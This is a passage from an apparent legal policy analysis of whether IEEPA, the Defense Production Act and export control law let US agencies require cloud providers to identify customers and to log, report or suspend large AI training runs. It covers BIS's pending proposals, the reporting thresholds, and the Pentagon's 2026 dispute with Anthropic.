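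Providers could have gained an exemption from the identification duties by setting up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". They would have had to look for warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond by monitoring or suspending accounts where appropriate. The Secretary would also have considered whether a provider had joined an industry consortium and voluntarily helped investigators. Exempt providers would still have had to report training runs.

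This exemption was closer to a capability duty than anything BIS proposed to require. It offered to excuse providers from paperwork if they built a detection system. An agency that doubts its power to order such a system can still offer this kind of exemption if it has clear authority to impose the duty it would waive.

### What Congress did for banks

The customer-identification program came from bank regulation, where it rests on an explicit statute. Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts. Section 311 of the same act authorized the Treasury to impose "special measures" against foreign banks and jurisdictions involved in money laundering. Executive Order 13984 adopted both approaches for cloud services without an equivalent act of Congress.

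Congress has since given another explicit instruction in the GENIUS Act of 2025, which covers issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value. In June 2026 the Treasury and four other agencies proposed customer-identification rules for these issuers in the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026). The law firm Troutman explains that the proposal carries out a core mandate of the act.

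Bank customer-identification rules cover both American and foreign customers because Congress ordered banks to identify both. The comparison with banks does little to weaken BIS's authority over foreign cloud customers, because IEEPA separately provides that authority. It is a much stronger objection to applying a bank-style program to all cloud customers.

### Objections, and the answers BIS gave

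BIS answered the 2021 comments when it published the draft. It dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, which commenters had called too burdensome, and excluded US providers' foreign subsidiaries. It also let each provider tailor its program to its size and risks. BIS did not formally reply to the April 2024 comments, because it would normally have done so in a final rule and it did not issue one.

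Many critics thought the rule would not catch hackers. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF shared the aim but expected the measures to be ineffective. The US Chamber of Commerce, in a letter by Voci (2024), argued that the program relied on truthful information from criminals, who could instead take over a legitimate American account. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, cited a presidential advisory committee that had reached much the same conclusion in 2023.

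This objection is strong for a hacker who needs one cheap server for an afternoon, but weaker for AI training. Renting tens of thousands of chips for months requires negotiating a contract and paying a very large bill, and a stolen password doesn't help much with either. A determined foreign developer would more likely use a shell company or a reseller, and the ownership checks and reseller duties might have been useful against those methods. A rule limited to large purchases of computing time would have kept most of this benefit and avoided many of the complaints.

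Commenters also raised concerns about foreign competition. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported customer identification in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* but advised BIS to hold back the AI-monitoring provisions until allies adopted matching rules. Voci worried that European customers would see the program as American surveillance and wanted to limit it to countries of concern. BIS had already said, in response to the earlier privacy comments, that it had tried to keep the rule consistent with foreign data-protection law. It had also said it had looked for ways to limit the cost to American business.

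Both ends of BIS's cost estimate were hard to believe. BIS expected the rule to affect between 25 and 1,837 companies and to cost between about $271,000 and $172 million a year. It allowed 20 minutes, or $39, for each identity check. For the low estimate, it assumed 20 companies with 100 new accounts each, which gives about $78,000 a year for the checks. The largest cloud companies have millions of customers, and at 100,000 checks per company the same formula gives $78 million. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a much higher figure per customer, from a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, but bank reviews can involve much more than confirming a name and address.

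The rule's broad scope made its cost harder to predict. BIS meant its definition of IaaS to be "expansive" and said it covered proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers. The coalition feared it would also cover blogging platforms and private browsing tools. None of these services is much use for training a leading AI model.

The coalition also raised three legal objections. Two, about American customers and about information, concern the limits of IEEPA itself. The third was procedural. BIS planned to define the models covered by the reporting duty in later "interpretive rules", which agencies can issue without public comment. The coalition argued that a threshold deciding who must report creates a legal duty and therefore requires public comment. BIS had weakened its position by calling its future decision "binding". It could have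 avoided the dispute by putting a figure, such as 10^26 operations, in the draft.

### A proposal left pending

The proposal appears to be still pending as of December 2026, with no sign that BIS has issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the draft. AGORA listed it as proposed in March 2025.

Executive Order 13984 is still in force. President Trump's June 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity and Amending Executive Order* (2025), mentioned it without revoking it. The June order also amended the original 2015 order so that two of its grounds for sanctions applied to "any foreign person" instead of "any person". This change affected sanctions, not customer identification, but it suggests that this administration prefers to use the cyber emergency against foreigners.

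The emergency is also still in force. President Trump renewed it in March 2025 (White House, 2025) and again a year later. His message to Congress in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) listed Executive Order 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency and Executive Order 14110 as revoked.

BIS could therefore resume work on the identification rules and special measures now, though it would be wise to seek new comments because the draft is almost three years old. But it would probably need a new presidential order to revive the training reports, because Congress gave IEEPA's powers to the President, who delegated the power to require these reports to Commerce through Executive Order 14110. In both cases, the obstacle has been a lack of will more than a lack of legal authority over foreign customers.

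### IEEPA rules that already bind American companies

The unfinished cloud proposal might suggest that IEEPA is suitable only for freezing assets and banning trade. Two sets of completed rules show otherwise.

The Justice Department published its rule on bulk sensitive data (28 CFR part 202) in January 2025. It restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to large collections of Americans' health, financial, location or genetic data. The rule bans some of these deals and sets conditions on others, such as an American company's contract with a Chinese-owned cloud vendor to store the data.

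Those conditions require the American company to control access, keep logs, and use encryption or similar methods so that the vendor cannot read the protected data. The company must also run a compliance program that tracks its data and checks its vendors' identities, have a senior employee certify the program every year, commission an annual audit, and keep records for ten years. The Justice Department began enforcing the audit and due-diligence duties in October 2025, under a President who had revoked much of his predecessor's technology policy.

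Commerce has used IEEPA in a similar way for foreign technology in American supply chains. Under an emergency that President Trump declared in 2019, it can review, ban or set conditions on transactions involving technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 it banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In January 2025 it issued a rule on internet-connected cars, which requires manufacturers and importers to check their supply chains for certain Chinese and Russian components, declare each year that they comply, and keep the evidence for ten years.

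These rules are the best evidence that IEEPA can support a capability duty. They require a company to build security controls before it enters a restricted data deal. BIS could similarly allow a cloud provider to rent large numbers of chips to foreign customers only if the provider can detect and log their training runs. Every large American provider has foreign customers and would be reluctant to lose them, so nearly all would have to build that capability.

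The condition would still depend on a company's foreign business. A company can avoid the bulk-data rule by refusing restricted deals, and a carmaker can choose other suppliers. Under a comparable cloud rule, a provider with only American customers would have no duties. A provider with both American and foreign customers would have a system technically able to monitor American training runs, but IEEPA would give the government no clear power to require that monitoring.

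### Whether the exception for information protects the cloud

Training a model on rented chips often means sending data across a border and bringing a finished model back. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the proposal would make it more expensive to serve foreigners and so would indirectly regulate this exchange of information, contrary to section 1702.

A court had accepted a related argument. In 2020 Commerce used IEEPA to forbid American companies to provide services such as hosting and content delivery for the video app TikTok. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, decided that December, Judge Carl Nichols blocked the bans. Although they applied to services rather than to the videos themselves, he found that they probably regulated personal communications and informational materials indirectly, which IEEPA does not allow.

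A customer-identification rule has a better chance of surviving than Commerce's attempt to shut down a video-sharing app, because the cloud proposal would have let a properly identified foreign customer upload whatever it liked. Also, under the exception, the President may not "regulate or prohibit" the movement of information, but the word "investigate" is absent, so a bare duty to keep records may fall outside it. That argument weakens once the provider must refuse customers who fail the check.

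The Justice Department's bulk-data rule limits IEEPA's exception for informational materials to expressive material and excludes technical or functional data. Under that reading, model weights would probably fall outside the exception, though a training set of books and photographs is harder to classify as functional. The statute does not make this distinction, and a court could reject it. A rule about who rents the chips would be easier for the government to defend than one about what data customers may send.

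### Identifying everyone to find the foreign customers

BIS was inconsistent about how much data providers would have to collect from Americans. In its explanation of the draft, BIS said that providers would collect the basic data from all prospective customers and verify only the foreign ones. The draft text required the full list only from foreign customers, but providers would have needed enough information from everyone to decide who was American. They would also have had to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be American. The exemption for wholly American accounts applied only after this check.

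Either way, Americans would have had to identify themselves to some extent under a statute about foreign interests. The coalition considered this unlawful, citing *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 Supreme Court case about the settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. The Court held that IEEPA let the President transfer frozen Iranian assets but not suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran, because a lawsuit was not itself a transaction in Iranian property. It upheld the suspension on other grounds, largely because Congress had long accepted such settlements. An American's cloud account is not a transaction in foreign property either, even if knowing about it would help the government.

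The government's best reply is the records power, which covers "any person" and any information "otherwise necessary to enforce" the rest of section 1702. A restriction on foreign customers would do little if they could avoid it by claiming to be American. Companies already check all their customers against the Treasury's sanctions lists to find those they may not serve, and the bulk-data rule expects companies to check their vendors similarly. Under sanctions law, though, companies screen Americans mostly to protect themselves from liability. BIS would have ordered the screening directly, which raises the question of where its authority over those Americans comes from.

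A rule that only required providers to ask all applicants where they live and who owns them, and to investigate doubtful answers, would probably survive a legal challenge. This is a small step, and the government needs it in order to use a power it clearly has. The justification weakens as providers collect more data about Americans and keep it longer. BIS seems to have seen the problem, since it asked whether providers should have to delete data from accounts that proved to be wholly American. Requiring deletion would have strengthened its case considerably.

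The government could also try to widen the meaning of "foreign". IEEPA covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest", and many American AI developers have foreign investors. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to unfreeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois. It held that a foreign interest depends on who benefits from the property, not who holds legal title. BIS's proposal would have treated an American company as partly foreign if a foreigner controlled it or owned a quarter of it. But a charity that holds money for people abroad is very different from a company with a few foreign shareholders. Treating every such company as foreign would remove almost all of the limit Congress wrote into IEEPA.

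### IEEPA against the test case

IEEPA supports part (a), the duty to identify customers, for foreign customers. It also supports a brief check to find out which customers are foreign, but not full identification of customers already known to be American.

**Detecting and logging training runs, part (b).** BIS could probably require providers to detect and log training runs as a condition of renting chips to foreigners. The power to regulate those transactions, the duty to keep "a full record", and the example of the bulk-data rule would all support such a requirement. An order to install detection equipment regardless of who the customers were would have much weaker support, because the provider's own machines are not foreign property.

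**Reporting training runs, part (c).** IEEPA's records power fits reporting on foreign customers' training runs almost exactly, though requiring the reports would take a new presidential order and a link to the declared threat. The power doesn't cover runs by American companies, so the reports would omit much of the training that matters most.

**Suspending runs on lawful order, part (d).** IEEPA is unusually strong against a foreign customer. The President may, without a judge's prior approval, block a dealing during an investigation and prohibit it afterwards. A provider facing a penalty of twice the contract's value would want to be able to cut the customer off quickly, even if no rule required it to build that capability. IEEPA would not authorize the same order against an American company with no foreign interest.

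All these duties would also depend on the emergency, which the President must renew every year. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs is another reason not to read the statute's verbs too broadly. Because the emergency could end or a court could read IEEPA narrowly, a provider would probably choose the cheapest detection system that satisfied the rule.

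## The Defense Production Act and the reporting of training runs

IEEPA does not cover a training run that involves only Americans. The DPA has no such limit, and the Biden administration used it to make American AI developers report their largest training runs. The act gives the government broad power to collect information but very little power to make a company build anything. Most of the act will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

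### What remains of a Korean War statute

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to supply the war in Korea. The original act let the President requisition property, cap wages and prices, settle labor disputes and control credit. Congress let those powers lapse after the war, according to testimony by a Congressional Research Service analyst (Levin 2025, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*). Three titles are still in use. Title I lets the President require companies to accept certain orders and fill them ahead of other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains the definitions, the power to collect information, and a procedure for voluntary agreements among companies, which gives participants a defense against antitrust claims.

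The reach of these powers depends largely on how the statute defines "national defense". The definition covers military and energy production, aid to foreign militaries, stockpiling, space, homeland security, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure, and "any directly related activity". Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure protection in 2003 and homeland security in 2009.

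Presidents have applied the Act's definition of national defense broadly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 priority orders and contracts after the 2017 hurricanes, some for housing, and the Biden administration invoked Title I in 2022 to relieve a shortage of infant formula. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties have used an ever-broader idea of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. The definition does not mention AI, but given how broadly it has been applied, it can probably cover software that the military uses.

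### What the government may demand under section 705

Section 705 of the act lets the President obtain information from "any person". It appears in the U.S. Code as section 4555, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The President may require people to file reports and keep records, inspect their books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The President may use this power "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so an agency can send a mandatory questionnaire without first writing a new rule.

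The information must be "necessary or appropriate" for enforcing or administering the act, and the text leaves that judgment to the President. In 2003 Congress specified that the power includes studies of whether the country's industrial base can support the national defense. An official must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

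The President has delegated this power to the Secretary of Commerce, and BIS uses it to survey particular industries. Most of these surveys attract little attention. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations to find out what was limiting 3D printing in defense production, Newsroom America reported.

If a company asks for confidential treatment of its answers under the DPA, officials may not publish or disclose them unless the President decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year. Companies can therefore report trade secrets more safely than in a public filing, but outside researchers learn almost nothing from the reports.

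Someone who willfully fails to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a company spending $100 million on a training run, but the prospect of prison may make the executives who sign the answers take them more seriously. The government's better option is to ask a federal court to order compliance, because a company that then defied the order would be in contempt.

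### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden's order applied this power to AI in October 2023. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023).

Developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly large, general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, had to report on an ongoing basis. The duty also covered companies that had shown an intent to develop such a model. They had to tell the government about:

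- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or do something dangerous, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued its own testing guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. The order did not require companies to run these tests, so developers that had not run them had no results to report.

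Under section 4.2(a), anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty applied most directly to cloud compute providers, but the section did not require them to report who was renting their clusters or what those customers were training. For American customers, the government relied on the developer to report the training run.

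The order set temporary thresholds in section 4.2(b) and left Commerce to revise them. BIS changed some of the terms in its 2024 proposal:

| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^26 operations |
| Cluster speed | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
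| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second, within a single data center | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, including activity planned for the next six months |

The cluster threshold covered machines that could train a reportable model in roughly a month. A cluster running at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training never reaches the theoretical maximum speed. At 40 percent of it, the cluster would need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

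The speed threshold for reporting clusters excluded slower ones that could do the same work over a longer period. An H100 chip has a theoretical maximum of roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision often used for training, so a reportable cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them. The 20,000 rented chips in the earlier example reach only a fifth of that speed but would still pass 10^26 operations after about 145 days. The developer would then have had to report the model, but the provider would not have had to report the cluster.

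The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, so the same 20,000 chips would have reached it in about three and a half hours. A provider looking only for unusually large jobs would have had no reason to notice such a run.

### From a first survey to an abandoned rule

The White House announced in late January 2024 that Commerce had used the DPA to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report information, including about their safety tests. BIS later called this first round a pilot survey. The government did not publish the answers.

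On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed making the reporting routine by adding AI to the regulations it already used for industry surveys. An American company would have had to notify BIS each quarter if it had crossed either threshold or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions on training, security and testing, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for the next seven quarters. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies.

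President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The proposal never took effect, and BIS appears to have done nothing further with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, tells agencies to work with companies on security and to assess how advanced models might help in cyberattacks and cyberdefense.

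The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but not the power to collect them. Commerce's authority over industry surveys comes from Executive Order 13603, which President Obama issued in 2012 and which Levin described in June 2025 as still in force. BIS could therefore send AI developers or cloud providers a new survey without a new presidential order, but it would probably need one to revive the training reports under IEEPA.

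### Did the reports have anything to do with defense production?

Soon after the order appeared, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that it turned a law for encouraging production into one for restraining innovation. BIS defended its approach in the 2024 proposal, arguing that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were coming to depend on advanced AI models. BIS said the government therefore needed to know what companies were developing, so that it could decide whether to encourage more development. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them.

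No court ruled on this dispute before President Trump revoked the order. BIS's argument depends on three premises, and they are not equally strong.

The claim that AI developers belong to the industrial base is the easiest to accept. Congress wrote in the act's opening findings that national security depends on domestic industry supplying "materials and services" for defense (U.S. Code, 2023). It added that the general competitiveness of American industry strongly influences military production. Leading AI developers sell to the Pentagon, and so do Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have provided it with cloud computing under a large shared contract since 2022. A critic can reply that nearly every industry sells something to the military, so "industrial base" would have no limit. That is a fair complaint about the statute, but it doesn't help a company that has defense contracts.

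Recurring reports would probably count as an assessment of the industrial base, especially in an industry that changes as quickly as AI. The main objection is that BIS surveys have usually been single exercises with a defined subject, while a report due every quarter with no end date looks more like permanent supervision. The requirement to define an inquiry's scope and purpose beforehand also suggests that the inquiry should be limited. But section 705 expressly mentions "reports" and "regulation", and nowhere restricts the government to asking once. Congress also declared in the act that agencies responsible for defense purchasing should "continuously assess" what domestic industry can do. Commerce is not mainly a defense purchaser, and a statement of policy is not a grant of power, but it would be odd to call continuous assessment national policy and forbid regular questions.

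The critics' best argument is against the claim that safety-test results serve that purpose. A test of whether a model resists manipulation helps show its value to the military, but a test of whether it helps an amateur make a pathogen mainly measures the danger to everyone else. The government could answer that "national defense" includes homeland security, but the 2003 sentence on industry studies concerns what industry can do to support the national defense, not every way its products might threaten it.

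There is some precedent for using this power to ask about security. In 2011, Bloomberg reported that Commerce had used it to question telecommunications companies about foreign-made equipment and security incidents on their networks. That survey concerned the safety of infrastructure the military relied on, so it supports questions about protecting model weights better than questions about biological weapons. A court could uphold most of the reporting and reject part of the testing section. The words "in his discretion" would help the government, but a judge might also apply the major questions doctrine to a large program based on a short clause.

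Courts would more readily accept a requirement that cloud compute providers report their capacity. The number of advanced chips in the country, their location and how much computing time is available on them are ordinary facts about industrial capability, like the capacity of shipyards or steel mills.

### Can a duty to keep records become a duty to build?

Section 705 does not mention equipment, systems or technical capabilities. The closest it comes to a capability duty is the power to require "the keeping of such records" as the government needs. A record-keeping order can cover future activity, so BIS could tell a provider to keep records of every customer job that passes 10^26 operations. The provider would then need some way to identify those jobs.

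For large runs, the billing records and basic hardware data that Heim and colleagues describe would probably be enough. BIS could require providers to record each large customer's number of chips, hours of use and average utilization rate. This would be a fairly natural use of a power to require records, and it would produce a rough version of the log in part (b) of the test case.

An order to develop new detection methods would be much harder to defend. If a customer divided a run among several accounts or disguised it as ordinary computing, the provider might need new software and staff to find it. Defending the order would require reading section 705 to let the government make a company invent a way to detect something, on the ground that whatever it detected would be a record.

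The rest of the act also counts against this reading. Title III expressly lets the government buy equipment and install it in private industrial facilities to expand production, which suggests that Congress addressed equipment explicitly when it meant to, and at the government's expense. The power to inspect "premises or property" lets officials visit a data center and look at what is there, but not require the provider to install new equipment.

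Section 705 cannot be read to let the government require a shutdown mechanism. The ability to stop a customer's job is neither information nor a record, and the government does not need it to study an industry.

### Priority orders and the threat against Anthropic

Title I is more forceful. Section 101(a) lets the President make "any person he finds to be capable" of performing a contract accept it and put it ahead of other work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. BIS runs the main system for these priority orders.

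The Title I power works through purchases: a government customer or its contractor places an order, and the supplier fills it ahead of other orders and gets paid. BIS's regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale. These exceptions are somewhat flexible. In April 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used Title I for a $489.4 million contract under which General Motors, a carmaker, would produce 30,000 ventilators. But General Motors had already begun preparing to make them with a specialist manufacturer, so the case is little evidence of whether the government can force an unwilling company to develop a new product.

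The Pentagon came close to raising that question in February 2026. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth reportedly gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until February 27 to agree, or the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the DPA. Amodei refused on February 26. He also said the threats contradicted each other, because the Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as a danger in one case and its product as essential in the other.

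The Pentagon did not explain its legal theory in any detail. It could have meant either of two demands:

- **The existing model without the restrictions.** Anthropic was plainly capable of supplying Claude, because it was already doing so. The government would have argued that the power to require "acceptance" of a contract includes the power to set its terms. Anthropic could have replied that Title I decides whose order comes first, and that the regulations protect a seller's regular terms.
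- **A model retrained to remove its safeguards.** This would have been a new product that Anthropic did not sell to anyone. The government would have had to show that Title I covers an order to design something, as well as an order to deliver it.

The Pentagon did not carry out the DPA threat, so no judge had to decide what Title I allows. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which relies on other laws. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

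A demand that Anthropic retrain its model would have resembled a capability duty, since the government would have been ordering a company to change its technology. The Pentagon wanted fewer controls, but the legal question would be much the same if it wanted more. If the government could use Title I to make Anthropic remove a safeguard, it could argue that it could also make Amazon add a monitoring system.

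Even then, the order would have to be tied to a purchase. The government could buy a monitoring service for the computing it rents and demand priority for that work. It would be much harder to describe monitoring *other* customers as performance of a government contract, because the provider would be delivering information about people who had nothing to do with the order.

The allocation power is a more promising legal basis. Advanced chips are scarce, and the President could in theory allocate time on them on the condition that providers log how customers use it. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, however, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. A plan to ration computing power in a shortage might meet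 those conditions, but one whose real purpose was to monitor training runs would have trouble doing so, because logging a run does not relieve the shortage.

### A power that keeps expiring

Congress has always given most of the DPA an end date. It has extended the act at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for several years and sometimes for a few days. In October 1990 it extended the act by five days and then by fifteen before letting it lapse until the following August. The recent history is similar:

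- **September 30, 2025:** Most of the act lapses during a dispute over government funding.
- **November 2025:** Congress revives it until January 30, 2026.
- **December 18, 2025:** The annual defense act extends it to September 30, 2026.
- **September 2, 2026:** President Trump signs a temporary funding law that extends it to December 11, 2026.

The latest extension is a single sentence in section 2004 of that law, H.R. 6500, which changes the date in the DPA's termination clause. The text is in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1, the day the House accepted the Senate's version by 370 votes to 48. The President signed the bill the next day (Smith, 2026, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). In late November, lawmakers still had to agree on government funding beyond December 11 (Newsroom America, 2026, *Media Monitor*). As of December 5, there was no sign of another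 DPA extension.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four DPA provisions that never expire, and Section 705 is not among them. The four cover limits on wage and price controls, legal protection for companies that obey DPA orders, voluntary agreements, and the review of foreign investments. Voluntary agreements are the most relevant to compute oversight. Cloud providers could use one to develop common detection methods with some protection from antitrust claims, but no provider would have to join.

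The text leaves some doubt about whether section 705 survives a lapse. The section entitles the President to collect information while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* ends all of Title VII except the permanent provisions, and section 705 is part of Title VII. The government could argue that the two extra years would be meaningless if the section expired with the rest of the title. A company could reply that Congress listed the exceptions and did not include section 705. Even if the government were right, it could demand only information needed to enforce or administer the act. With most of the act expired, that would more naturally mean checking old contracts than starting a new survey of AI developers.

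Section 706 lets the government pursue earlier violations even after the Act lapses. Uncertainty about renewal matters more for future compliance, because a cloud provider would be reluctant to spend two years building a monitoring system under a statute that Congress has recently extended for a few months at a time.

### What the pending revision would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. It had no companion bill in the Senate as of August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). House members also drafted a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) posted that amendment in June.

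The bill would narrow Title I by letting the President use priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. At present the President needs only to consider an order necessary or appropriate for national defense. A future threat like the one against Anthropic would therefore require one of these emergencies. That requirement might be easy to meet, since the cyber emergency that supports the IEEPA rules has been in force since 2015, but the government would have to show that its order addressed that emergency, which is more specific than showing that it would help the military.

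The changes to information collection are smaller. The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still very little for a leading AI company. The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would make the same increase for violations of Title I. The President could not use the information collected to obtain sensitive personal data, which the bill defines broadly to include anything whose disclosure could cause substantial embarrassment or inconvenience. A provider's list of individual customers and their payment details could easily meet this definition.

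The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how AI and other fields affect activities essential to national defense. Creating it would strengthen the argument that AI is part of the industrial base. The bill would not add an oversight capability duty. Its most useful provision for anyone planning a reporting program would be the five-year extension.

### The DPA against the test case

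The DPA's main advantages over IEEPA are that it treats American and foreign customers alike and does not currently require an emergency. However, it provides weak authority for imposing the two capability duties.

| Part of the test case | Section 705 | Title I |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Identify customers | Weak. BIS could ask what a provider already knows about customers training large models, but a general identity check has little to do with studying industry. | No support. |
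| (b) Detect and log large runs | Partial. BIS could require records based on billing and hardware data, but probably not new detection technology. | Possible for computing that the government buys. For other customers, only through an untested use of the allocation power. |
| (c) Report the runs | Strong, if BIS connects the reports to a study of industrial capability. | Unnecessary. |
| (d) Suspend runs on lawful order | No support. | Indirect. A priority order for computing power could push a commercial run aside. |

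The last entry describes a side effect of Title I. If the military needed 20,000 chips at once, a provider might have to interrupt a customer's training run to supply them. But the government would have to want the computing power for a defense purpose, and could not honestly place the order just to stop a run it considered dangerous.

Section 705 could be more useful combined with IEEPA. If BIS used IEEPA to make detection and logging a condition of renting chips to foreigners, section 705 might let it require providers to keep and report the same records about Americans, subject to privacy law. Together the two statutes could come close to parts (b) and (c) for all customers. But BIS would need a genuine defense study to justify the American half, and the combined program would depend on the President continuing to renew the emergency and Congress continuing to extend the DPA.

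## Export control law and remote access to chips

The DPA expires unless Congress extends it, and IEEPA requires an emergency that the President renews every year. ECRA is permanent and requires no emergency, and since November 19, 2026 it has supported a binding rule on renting out AI chips. Its weakness as a basis for the test case is that it mostly regulates goods that leave the United States, and a provider that keeps its chips in Virginia is not exporting anything.

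### What the statute controls

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section directs the President to control "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items under US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its end use or end user within a single foreign country. Under BIS's regulations, many chips made abroad with American technology are also under US jurisdiction, so the regulations can bind a foreign data center that has never dealt with an American company.

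The same section covers some activities of Americans, wherever they are, even if no item moves. It reaches only activities related to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services.

Under 50 U.S.C. 4813, Commerce can list end uses that threaten national security and restrict exports for them, so a chip that needs no license for a hospital may need one for a weapons laboratory in the same city. Commerce can also attach conditions to licenses, "require measures for compliance", and demand the information it needs to run the export control system. This language is broader than anything in section 705 of the DPA, but all of these powers serve to control exports, reexports, transfers and the activities the statute lists.

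The government ran export controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for many years before 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and repealed the lapsed 1979 export act, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter. ECRA kept one of IEEPA's limits, the exception for informational materials, which matters little for chips but could matter for model weights.

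ECRA also frees BIS from most ordinary rulemaking procedure. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section exempts the act from the Administrative Procedure Act's (APA) requirements for notice and comment and its provisions on judicial review. BIS can therefore issue an interim final rule without showing good cause. Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that Commerce cited ECRA when it skipped prior comment in November. The President need only notify one committee in each house of Congress before amending the export regulations. A company can still argue that a rule is unconstitutional or plainly outside the statute, but it cannot seek judicial review under the APA.

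The penalties are similar to IEEPA's. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American exports, which may be the worst penalty for a data center operator.

### Why renting was not exporting

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the export regulations applied to grid and cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider was not sending the customer any commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and it was not the exporter of any results that a foreign customer took abroad.

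BIS made two exceptions. A provider that sent the customer controlled software or technical manuals would be exporting them. A provider also needed a license if it knew its service would directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries with missiles, because that restriction covered services as well as goods. As in the 2024 cloud proposal, "knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable.

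The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) considered a related question in an opinion about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes that opinion as reaffirming the earlier position.

The gap became more important once the United States restricted the chips themselves. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement also covers those companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a license to buy the chips, but it could rent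 them from a local data center without one.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

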